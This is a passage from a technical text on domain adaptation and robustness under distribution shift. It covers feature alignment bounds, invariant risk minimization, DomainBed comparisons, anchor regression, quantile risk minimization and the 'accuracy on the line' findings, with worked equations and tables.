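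Now let the feature be $x+1$ for source inputs and $x-1$ for target inputs. The feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no domain classifier can use it to tell them apart. But inputs with label 1 have features in the upper half of the range in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier's answer for a given feature value is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so its source and target error rates sum to 1.

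The bound still holds here because $R^*$ depends on the features. $R^*$ rose from 0 for the original inputs to 1 after the alignment. Treating it as a constant hides this increase, as Arjovsky and colleagues also point out.

The example also has a harmless alignment, in which the feature for target inputs is $2-x$. The distributions match just as well, and label 1 lies in the upper half in both domains. Both alignments give the same source error and the same distance between domains, so we cannot tell from unlabelled target data which one training has found. DANN therefore depends on the unstated assumption that training matches each class with the same class in the other domain. This is plausible when the domains differ by a small rotation, but much less plausible when they look entirely different.

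### When label rates differ

In the interval example, the developer was unlucky in the choice of alignment. When the labels have different frequencies in the two domains, every perfect alignment causes errors. Suppose 90% of source examples and 10% of target examples have label 1, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. Any classifier on these features must then answer 1 equally often in both, say at a rate $r$. Its source error is at least $|0.9-r|$ and its target error at least $|r-0.1|$, so

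$$R_S+R_T\;\ge\;|0.9-r|+|r-0.1|\;\ge\;0.8$$

With aligned features, a classifier that is perfect in the source predicts 1 for 90% of target examples, although only 10% have that label, so it is wrong on at least 80% of them. This holds even if every input has one correct label that is the same in both domains. A flexible enough model trained without alignment could then label every input correctly in both domains, so the alignment itself creates the conflict between source and target accuracy.

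Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

$$R_S+R_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

$Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the distributions of the true labels in the source and target domains, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the distributions of the features. The bound applies when there are two classes and the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. The distance $d_{JS}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M=(P+Q)/2$:

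$$d_{JS}(P,Q)^2=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The logarithm is base 2, because Zhao and colleagues give the divergence a maximum of 1. With natural logarithms, the maximum would be about 0.69.

The proof relies on the fact that a classifier's predictions cannot differ between domains by more than the features do. If the features barely differ but the true labels differ a lot, the predictions must be far from the true labels in at least one domain.

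For label rates of 90% and 10%, the average distribution is 50:50 and the divergence is 0.53. With perfectly aligned features, the lower bound is about 0.27, which is correct but much weaker than the 0.8 from the simple argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight. In the interval example, where the label rates are equal, the bound is 0 although the errors sum to 1.

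Milder differences in label rates do less damage. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source with 50% of each label and a target with 90% of one. An aligned classifier that is perfect in the source could still be right on 60% of target examples, so their limit of at most 20% is too pessimistic. Even 60% is poor, though, because, as they note, plain training on the source would have carried over to the target.

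Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three digit image datasets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline is consistent with the lower bound, but a gradual mismatch of classes, as in the interval example, would produce the same pattern. In both cases, a developer without target labels cannot tell when to stop training.

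### Alignment within classes

The natural reply is to align the features separately within each class. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, define *generalized label shift* as the condition

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every label }y$$

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is rarely realistic. A handwritten 7 and a 7 on a house number look different as images, but a feature that captures the outline could have the same distribution for 7s in both collections. Unlike aligning the overall feature distributions, matching features within each class is compatible with a perfect classifier whatever the label rates in each domain.

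If the condition holds, the source and target error rates of any classifier on those features sum to at most twice its highest per-class error rate in the source. In the pneumonia example, the rule "diagnose pneumonia if there is a shadow" misses 20% of patients with the disease and misdiagnoses 10% of the others, so its error rates in the two hospitals can sum to at most 40%. They sum to about 24%. The guarantee limits the total error but doesn't make the rule the best one in each hospital. Where 1% of patients have pneumonia, the rule is wrong about 10% of the time, while always answering "no" is wrong 1% of the time.

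The developer has no target labels and so cannot align the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore reweight the source examples so that their label rates match the target's, then align the target features with the reweighted source features. If 90% of source examples and 10% of target examples have label 1, source examples with label 1 get a weight of 1/9 and those with label 0 get a weight of 9.

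They estimate the target's label rates from the classifier's error rates on source data and its predictions on target data, extending a technique that Lipton, Wang and Smola developed for ordinary label shift. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of source examples in each class and predicts label 1 for 18% of target examples. If a share $p$ of target examples has label 1, the classifier should predict 1 at a rate of $0.9p+0.1(1-p)$. Setting this equal to 0.18 gives $p=0.1$.

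The reweighting improved DANN and two related methods, with the largest gains where label rates differed most. It corrects for unequal label rates but would not help in the interval example, where the rates are already equal, so every weight is 1 and the classes can still end up swapped. The proof that reweighted alignment produces class-wise alignment needs a further assumption that can only be checked with target labels, for example that each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that this region is the same in both domains.

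Class-wise alignment can also be the wrong goal. If a hospital starts to receive sicker patients, more of its pneumonia images will show severe cases, although each image still warrants the same diagnosis. Class-wise alignment then penalizes features that show severity, because their distribution within the class has changed. Arjovsky and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for inputs with finitely many values and randomly flipped labels. For almost all changes that affect only the input frequencies, no informative features satisfy class-wise alignment exactly, even though the same classifier on the raw input is best in both domains.

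### From one known target to unseen domains

Alignment requires at least unlabelled data from the target domain, and it gives no guarantee on any other domain. Suppose hospitals A and B use the same brand of scanner and hospital C uses another. A domain classifier can't use features that depend on the brand to tell A from B, so alignment leaves those features in place, and they may fail at C. Alignment may also remove a feature that differs between A and B but would have been useful at C.

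Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, extend the theory to unseen domains by aligning several source domains with each other. For an unseen domain $U$, they find the mixture of source domains that lies closest to it, with weight $\pi_i$ on source $i$. The error in $U$ is then at most

$$R_U(f)\;\le\;\sum_i\pi_i R_i(f)+\epsilon+\gamma+\Delta$$

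where $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between any two source domains, $\gamma$ is the distance from $U$ to the closest mixture, and $\Delta$ measures how differently $U$ and that mixture label the same inputs.

Training can reduce the source errors and $\epsilon$, but $\gamma$ and $\Delta$ depend on the unseen domain. A mixture only combines data from the sources in some proportion. A hospital that takes 30% of its images from A and 70% from B is a mixture of the two, but a hospital with a new type of scanner is not, even if its images look halfway between theirs. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training domains matters as well as the amount of data, because a new domain is more likely to lie near a mixture of many different sources.

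### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, puts the constraint on predictions instead of on the distribution of features. It looks for features $\phi$ and a classifier $w$ that minimize the total risk in the training domains, on the condition that $w$ is the best classifier on those features in each domain:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d$$

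Their regression example shows how this differs from alignment. The label equals $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ equals the label plus noise, and the variance $\sigma^2$ of $x_1$ changes by domain. In training domains with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, the best coefficients for predicting the label from $x_2$ alone are 0.952 and 0.976, so no single classifier on $x_2$ is best in both. The best coefficient for $x_1$ alone is exactly 1 in both, so IRM can keep $x_1$. Feature alignment would reject $x_1$, the only stable feature, because its variance differs between the domains.

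The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it means solving one training problem inside another. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues let $\phi$ produce the prediction itself and add a penalty:

$$\min_\phi\;\sum_d\left[R_d(\phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_d(w\cdot\phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The penalty measures whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in domain $d$. Suppose a network predicts the label of a coloured digit from colour alone, with a confidence of 85%. This confidence is too low in a domain where colour is right 90% of the time and too high in one where it is right 80%, so the penalty is positive in both. The penalty is zero for a network that uses shape with a confidence of 75%. That network loses the extra accuracy that colour would have given in the training domains, although a moderate $\lambda$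 can keep part of it.

IRM needs training domains that differ in how misleading features relate to the label. If colour predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both training domains, IRM's criterion would not exclude it. The formal guarantee covers only linear features, and the number of training domains it requires grows with the number of input variables. With 100 input variables and 50 independent features, the guarantee requires more than 52 suitably different domains. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two domains were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear features, which are what neural networks learn.

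### Comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020, papers on domain generalization had reported many gains for invariance methods, but under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common benchmark, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and averaged the accuracy on the hidden domains. "Ordinary training" here means minimizing the average loss over the pooled training domains. CORAL aligns features by matching only their means and covariances.

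| Method | Average of seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | Same, settings chosen on the hidden domain | ColoredMNIST, settings chosen on training domains | Same, settings chosen on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| DANN within classes | 66.1% | 68.7% | 51.9% | 62.0% |
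| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them directly. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, varied image transformations during training and careful tuning. They add that other methods might also improve with the same care, so the benchmark doesn't refute the earlier papers.

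The choice of datasets partly explains this result. In all of them except ColoredMNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. A single classifier can therefore do well in every domain, and ordinary training already optimizes for one.

ColoredMNIST contains an unstable feature, colour, and IRM beat ordinary training on it by almost twelve points, but only when the settings were chosen with data from the hidden domain. When they were chosen on the training domains, the advantage disappeared. Models that use colour are more accurate in the training domains than models that ignore it, so choosing settings by accuracy there favours the models IRM is meant to avoid. Choosing settings by accuracy in the hidden domain avoids this problem, but that is oracle selection, which requires data from a domain that is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark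 that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label a few.

### Invariance on a pretrained model

DomainBed's networks started from features learned on ImageNet. More recent models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text from the web, have seen far more domains and so have more knowledge to lose. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing such a model's features to be invariant can erase knowledge that helps it generalize. For example, the features that distinguish a sketch from a photograph differ between domains, but the model may need them to interpret the sketch correctly.

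In one experiment, they used this effect on purpose because they wanted a version of CLIP that had not seen certain styles of image. They used gradient reversal to make its features for DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, indistinguishable from its features for random noise, while training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and average accuracy on 33 test datasets outside DomainNet fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Training on the captioned images alone lowered these figures only to 57.2% and 49.7%. Aligning images with noise is much harsher than aligning one hospital with another, so these results don't show how large the loss would be in normal use. But they do show that adversarial alignment can remove abilities well beyond the domain to which a developer applies it.

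Son and colleagues then fine-tuned this reduced model on ImageNet and measured accuracy on the 33 test datasets. Their own method, CLIP-DCA, keeps information about the domain in the features and is designed to exclude it only from the final classification. It adds a second output layer, the *domain head*, alongside the class head, which predicts the class. The domain head learns to match images with descriptions of their style, using 4,096 generated images in 512 styles such as pixel art. A further penalty reduces the correlation between the outputs of the two heads, so that the class prediction depends less on style. After training, the model uses only the class head.

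| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet | 33 test datasets | 33 test datasets, with the captioned images added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.5% | |
| Ordinary | 69.8% | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 70.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 75.3% | 48.6% | 52.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet alone lowered performance across the test datasets by 1.9 points, and DANN made that drop 1.1 points larger. CLIP-DCA outperformed both methods on ImageNet and on the test datasets, so neither was on the frontier of the trade-off between ImageNet and test-dataset performance. Adding captioned images to ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on the test datasets by 5.4 points, compared with 5.0 points from switching to CLIP-DCA without them, so broader training data improved robustness at least as much as the new method did.

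CLIP-DCA's advantage depends on more than its generated images. In the runs with captioned images, teaching the model about styles without the penalty that separates the two heads gave 49.1%, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the penalty raised this to 50.8%, and also training the text side of the model to recognize styles raised it to 52.1%. These results support the claim that learning about domains helps only if the classifier can disregard them. However, the penalty only removes correlation, which doesn't guarantee that the class prediction is independent of style.

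The advantage has limits. When Son and colleagues started from the original CLIP, every method that updated the whole model, including CLIP-DCA, scored below the untouched model on the datasets least like ImageNet. Methods that trained only a small number of added parameters did best there, gaining one or two points.

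## Choosing how much robustness to buy: from best fit to worst case

Relying only on stable features, as invariant risk minimization tries to do, can lower accuracy by as much as 15 points in the training domains of the coloured digits. That is a large loss if the new domain turns out to resemble the old ones. A developer who expects moderate changes may prefer to give up a little accuracy in familiar domains for protection against changes up to a certain size.

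We can express this choice as minimizing the worst risk over a set $\mathcal D$ of possible domains:

$$\min_f\;\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\;R_d(f)$$

The developer sets the level of robustness by choosing $\mathcal D$. If the set contains only the training distribution, the solution is the model that fits it best. If it contains each training domain separately, the solution is the model that does best in its worst training domain, an approach known as GroupDRO. If it contains every domain that could arise from changing the inputs by any amount, while the process that turns inputs into labels stays the same, the solution for linear models with squared error is the *causal predictor*, which gives each input a weight equal to its own effect on the label. Adding domains to the set never lowers the best achievable worst-case risk and often raises it.

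### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) propose a method for the sets between these extremes in *Anchor regression*. Training requires an *anchor*, a variable that accounts for some of the variation in the data and that no other variable influences. The anchor is often the name of the domain.

Take a linear predictor with coefficients $b$. In domain $d$, its errors $Y-b^\top X$ have a mean $\mu_d(b)$ and a variance $\sigma_d^2(b)$. A nonzero mean indicates that the model predicts systematically too high or too low in that domain. The mean squared error is $\sigma_d^2+\mu_d^2$, and anchor regression gives the two parts different weights:

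$$\min_b\;\sum_d w_d\left[\sigma_d^2(b)+\gamma\,\mu_d(b)^2\right]$$

Here $w_d$ is the share of the training data that comes from domain $d$, and $\gamma$ sets how much systematic errors count. The general form also allows numerical anchors. If $r=Y-b^\top X$ is the error and $P_A r$ is the best linear prediction of that error from the anchor $A$, the objective is

$$\mathbb E\big[(r-P_A r)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[(P_A r)^2\big]$$

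Three values of $\gamma$ give familiar methods:

- At $\gamma=0$, systematic errors don't count. The result is the same as subtracting each domain's averages from its inputs and labels before fitting.
- At $\gamma=1$, the objective is the ordinary mean squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares.
- As $\gamma\to\infty$, the systematic errors have to be as small as possible in every training domain. If the anchor affects the label only through the inputs, and varies them in enough ways, the result is the causal predictor. Economists know this case as instrumental variables regression.

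The computation only requires multiplying each domain's average inputs and average label by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaving the variation around those averages unchanged, and running ordinary least squares. With $\gamma=4$, the model in effect trains on domains whose averages are twice as far apart as in the real data.

### A worked example

Suppose $X$ is the dose of a drug that a patient receives, measured relative to the average. Doctors give sicker patients more, and some hospitals prescribe more freely than others, so $X=A+H$, where $A$ is the hospital's prescribing habit and $H$ is the severity of the illness, which nobody records. The label is a blood value that both the drug and the illness raise, $Y=X+H$. In the training data, $A$ and $H$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. (This simplifies an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues.)

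The error of the prediction $bX$ is

$$Y-bX=(1-b)A+(2-b)H$$

The anchor $A$ predicts the first term but not the second, so the objective is $(2-b)^2+\gamma(1-b)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b=\frac{2+\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

The values $\gamma=0$, 1, 4 and infinity give $b=2$, 1.5, 1.2 and 1. In a new group of hospitals where $A$ has mean square $s^2$, the mean squared error is $s^2(1-b)^2+(2-b)^2$.

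| Predictor | $s^2=0$ | $s^2=1$ (as in training) | $s^2=4$ | $s^2=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=2$ ($\gamma=0$) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| $b=1.5$ ($\gamma=1$, least squares) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| $b=1.2$ ($\gamma=4$) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| $b=1$ ($\gamma\to\infty$, causal) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each predictor has the lowest error in one column. If all hospitals prescribe alike, the illness can be inferred exactly from the dose, and $b=2$ makes no errors. Among these four, $b=2$ is best up to $s^2=1/3$, $b=1.5$ from there to about 1.9, $b=1.2$ up to 9, and $b=1$ above 9. The causal predictor's error is the same in every column because it counts only the drug's own effect and doesn't use the dose to infer the illness.

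The more robust the model already is, the more error it must accept at $s^2=1$ to remove a given amount at $s^2=25$. Lowering $b$ from 1.5 to 1.2 adds 0.18 to the error at $s^2=1$ and removes 4.86 at $s^2=25$. Lowering it further to 1 adds another 0.32 and removes only 0.64.

This trade-off is unavoidable for an unseen hospital, because the best $b$ depends on $s^2$, which can't be inferred from a single patient's dose. Between 1 and 1.5, any change in $b$ that reduces error at the training hospitals increases it at hospitals with more extreme habits, and vice versa. The conflict would disappear if the model were given $A$, since $Y=2X-A$ exactly. A hospital could provide its $A$ by sharing its patients' doses without their blood values, because the average dose equals $A$ as long as its patients are as ill on average as those in training.

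### How large a shift γ covers

The example's objective is the error formula with $\gamma$ in place of $s^2$. Setting $\gamma=4$ therefore gives the best linear predictor at $s^2=4$, and its error is at most 0.80 for any smaller $s^2$.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for linear systems in general. They assume that each variable is a weighted sum of the others, plus noise, plus an effect of the anchor. If the vector $Z$ lists the inputs, the label and any hidden variables, this means

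$$Z=BZ+\varepsilon+MA$$

In a new domain, a shift $v$ replaces the anchor's effect $MA$, while the weights $B$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ stay the same. For every $b$, the anchor regression objective then equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts in the set

$$C_\gamma=\{v:\;vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb E[AA^\top]\,M^\top\}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that in every direction, the squared shift is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared shift in training. So $\gamma=4$ covers shifts up to twice the typical size in training, and $\gamma=25$ covers up to five times.

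The proof starts from the linearity of the system, which makes the prediction error in the new domain $c^\top(\varepsilon+v)$ for some vector $c$ that depends on $b$. The noise has mean zero, so the mean squared error is $\mathbb E[(c^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(c^\top v)^2$. The first term is the same in every domain. The second has a maximum of $\gamma\,\mathbb E[(c^\top MA)^2]$ over $C_\gamma$, which is the penalty term of the objective.

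The theorem also shows that ordinary least squares, the case $\gamma=1$, already protects against shifts of the size typical in training. This may partly explain why ordinary training is hard to beat when new domains differ no more than the training domains did.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method by predicting 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, with the day as the anchor. As $\gamma$ rose, errors fell on the worst days and rose slightly on the best ones. The 90th percentile of daily error was lowest when $\gamma$ was about 2, and tuning $\gamma$ lowered it by 10% compared with least squares.

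### The probability of doing well in a new domain

Developers may find it hard to say how large a shift they expect. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, let them specify a probability instead. They assume that the training domains and future domains are independent draws from the same distribution $Q$ over domains. For a chosen probability $\alpha$, *quantile risk minimization* looks for the model with the lowest risk level $t$ that holds in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of domains:

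$$\min_{f,\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{d\sim Q}\big(R_d(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ this minimizes the risk in the median domain, and at $\alpha=1$ it minimizes the worst case.

The algorithm computes the model's risk in each training domain, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of those risks, and minimizes the curve's $\alpha$-quantile. If the curve is a normal distribution, that quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple is 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. Suppose one model's risks have mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.10, and another's have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.03. The first model has the lower quantile at $\alpha=0.5$, but at $\alpha=0.9$ the second does, with 0.29 against 0.33. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the standard deviation dominates and training pushes the model towards equal risk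 in every domain. For linear models, under further conditions, this again gives the causal predictor. GroupDRO uses only the observed risks, whereas the smooth curve extends beyond the worst of them.

If all variables are jointly normal, choosing $\gamma$ is equivalent to choosing $\alpha$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that anchor regression then minimizes the $\alpha$-quantile of the error across anchor values, where $\gamma$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Least squares corresponds to $\alpha=0.68$, and $\gamma=4$ corresponds to $\alpha$ of about 0.95. If hospitals' habits in the example are normally distributed, $b=1.2$ gives the lowest error level that holds in about 95% of hospitals.

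Eastwood and colleagues trained models to recognize animals in pictures from 243 automatic wildlife cameras and tested them on 48 others, treating each camera as a domain. The table shows the loss on the test cameras (lower is better).

| Training method | Mean | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
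| Quantile, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

As expected, raising $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.99 improved results on the worst camera and worsened them at the 90th percentile. More surprisingly, all three quantile models in the table beat ordinary training even on the mean, which ordinary training is supposed to optimize. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may not be typical of the training cameras. If so, the comparison favours robust models but also violates the assumption behind $\alpha$.

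Average performance did get worse, as expected, on a dataset of molecules with 43,793 test domains. Compared with ordinary training, $\alpha=0.99$ raised the mean loss from 0.051 to 0.053 and lowered the worst domain's loss from 16.04 to 7.16. The domains averaged fewer than four molecules each, so the worst loss is a noisy measure. On five of the DomainBed datasets, quantile risk minimization averaged 64.1% accuracy, ordinary training 63.3% and CORAL 64.6%. Those datasets have only four or six domains each, which is too few to estimate a quantile.

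The meaning of $\alpha$ depends on the new domain being drawn at random from the same distribution as the training domains. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, for example because hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data to fit the assumption, such as by choosing 100 American hospitals at random to train a model that will be deployed across the country. Even then, the probability refers to a randomly chosen hospital, so a model with $\alpha=0.9$ may do badly in the same tenth of hospitals every day.

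### Rare shifts and noisy domains

Anchor regression measures the typical shift in training by an average, so a large but rare shift barely affects that measure. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the training data, the first input shifts by 1 up or down, and in the other 10%, the second input shifts by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs ($0.9\times1^2$ and $0.1\times3^2$). Protecting against a shift of 3 in the second input therefore requires $\gamma=10$, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first. Such shifts in the first input never occurred in training, and protecting against them reduces accuracy in the common domains.

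Londschien's method averages the squared systematic errors over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of domains rather than over all of them, so a *smaller* $\alpha$ means more caution. In the example, $\alpha=0.1$ covers the rare shifts with $\gamma=1$. The method has no advantage when the shifts are spread evenly around an ellipse, as normally distributed shifts are, because anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$ then gives the same predictor with less sampling error.

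The same paper explains a weakness of GroupDRO and quantile methods. Both score each domain by its total risk, which includes noise that no model could predict. A hospital with unusually unpredictable patients then gets extra weight, although this does not make the model more robust. Penalizing only the systematic error $\mu_d$ avoids the problem.

Londschien tested this on New York taxi fares, treating each pickup zone as a domain. He trained models on six million trips from July 2019 and used them to predict fares in April 2020, early in the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones and left the mean error about the same.

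### Shifts of a new kind

All these methods learn from the training domains what kinds of change to expect. In the worked example, only the hospitals' habits varied. Suppose that a new hospital has the same range of habits but much sicker patients, so $H$ has mean square 25 and $A$ has mean square 1. The error is then $(1-b)^2+25(2-b)^2$:

| | $b=2$ | $b=1.5$ | $b=1.2$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
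| Error when illness shifts | 1 | 6.50 | 16.04 | 25 |

The ranking is now the reverse of the one for $s^2=25$, with the causal predictor the worst of the four. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which least squares beats the causal predictor for shifts of any size in a hidden variable. If illness had also varied with the anchor in training, the penalty would have accounted for it.

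Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate the lowest worst-case error that any method could achieve when the inputs shift in directions that training did not contain. When these shifts are large, the best linear predictor stops using the inputs in those directions. Anchor regression keeps using them, so its worst-case error grows faster than necessary. When all of the shifts are new, its error grows at the same rate as that of least squares.

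Kostin and colleagues also predicted the activity of 28 genes, each from three related genes. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of the three had been switched off. Anchor regression was among the best methods when the test cells had the same gene switched off as in training, but it fell further behind the best achievable result as a larger share of the test cells had a different gene switched off.

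Protection can also fall short if the anchor contains measurement error. Suppose the only record of hospitals' habits is a survey, and half the variance in its answers is error. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, show that the largest mean square covered is then $1+(\gamma-1)\rho$ instead of $\gamma$, where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that is not error. Here $\rho=0.5$, so with $\gamma=4$ the largest mean square covered is 2.5. Developers usually can't determine $\rho$ from one survey, but a second survey with independent errors lets them recover the full guarantee.

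### Nonlinear models and the choice of γ

The theorem holds for linear systems, but most current models are nonlinear. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) proposes learning features in which the relations are linear, then applying a robust linear method to them. The guarantee then depends on finding the right features.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of anchor regression so far, on records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents. The test covered both the linear method and boosted trees with the same penalty, for which no comparable guarantee exists. When the trees predicted a marker of kidney function 24 hours ahead, a suitable $\gamma$ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in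 four unseen databases and by about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital. In several databases, even these small reductions meant that a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improved model. Some databases showed no gain.

A good $\gamma$ makes these gains possible, but it is difficult to find without data from the target. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and chose the $\gamma$ that gave the best predictions on it. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for hospitals similar to those in training but too low for the most dissimilar ones. Choosing $\gamma$ from an expected shift size, as the theorem suggests, was also difficult, because for linear models the best $\gamma$ also depended on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. Making this penalty ten times stronger lowered the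 best $\gamma$ by a factor of about ten, and the theory does not explain why.

A developer who can get some labelled target data can also refit the robust model on them while penalizing large departures from its original coefficients. Interpolating between the weights of two models offers a similar compromise. Londschien and colleagues found that the source model alone was best with very few local patients, the refitted model with more, and a purely local model with many. For five of the six main databases, the outside data helped as much as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For the children's hospital, they helped only as much as data from about 100 local patients in predicting two of the blood values, so local data from a few hundred children would have helped more there than any choice of $\gamma$.

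## Does accuracy in one domain come at the expense of others? What measurements show

The methods in the previous section give up some accuracy in familiar domains to do better in unfamiliar ones. Researchers have used two kinds of comparison to find out how often this tradeoff occurs in practice. In the first, they test many models to see whether those that are more accurate in the target domain are also more accurate in other domains. In the second, they adapt a single model further to the target domain and compare its accuracy in other domains before and after.

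The two comparisons can give opposite answers about the same models. In these invented figures, developers fine-tune three pretrained models on data from hospital B and also test them at hospital C:

| Model | B before | C before | B after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 65% | 80% | 62% |
| Medium | 78% | 73% | 87% | 70% |
| Large | 85% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

The model that is better at B is also better at C, both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning lowers every model's score on C by three points. A hospital needs to compare the models with each other to choose which one to buy, and to compare each model's scores from before and after to decide whether to fine-tune.

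### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, made the first comparison on a very large scale, with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They trained each model on one dataset, tested it on new samples from that dataset and on a shifted one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the one from 50% to 51%.

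On these axes, the models often lay very close to a rising straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
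| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the training set size, training length or model settings moved models along the line relating accuracy on the original collection to accuracy on the new one, but not away from it. This also partly answers the second question, because the two accuracies rose together during training for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

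For some domain shifts, there was no linear relationship between accuracy in the training domain and accuracy in the new one. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy in the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% in a new hospital.

### Why the line can be straight

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces the pattern. Two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and the $d$ inputs are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. In the new domain the centre moves to $y\mu'$, where $\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy in the original domain is

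$$\mathrm{acc}_{ID}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Putting the new centre and standard deviation into the same formula gives

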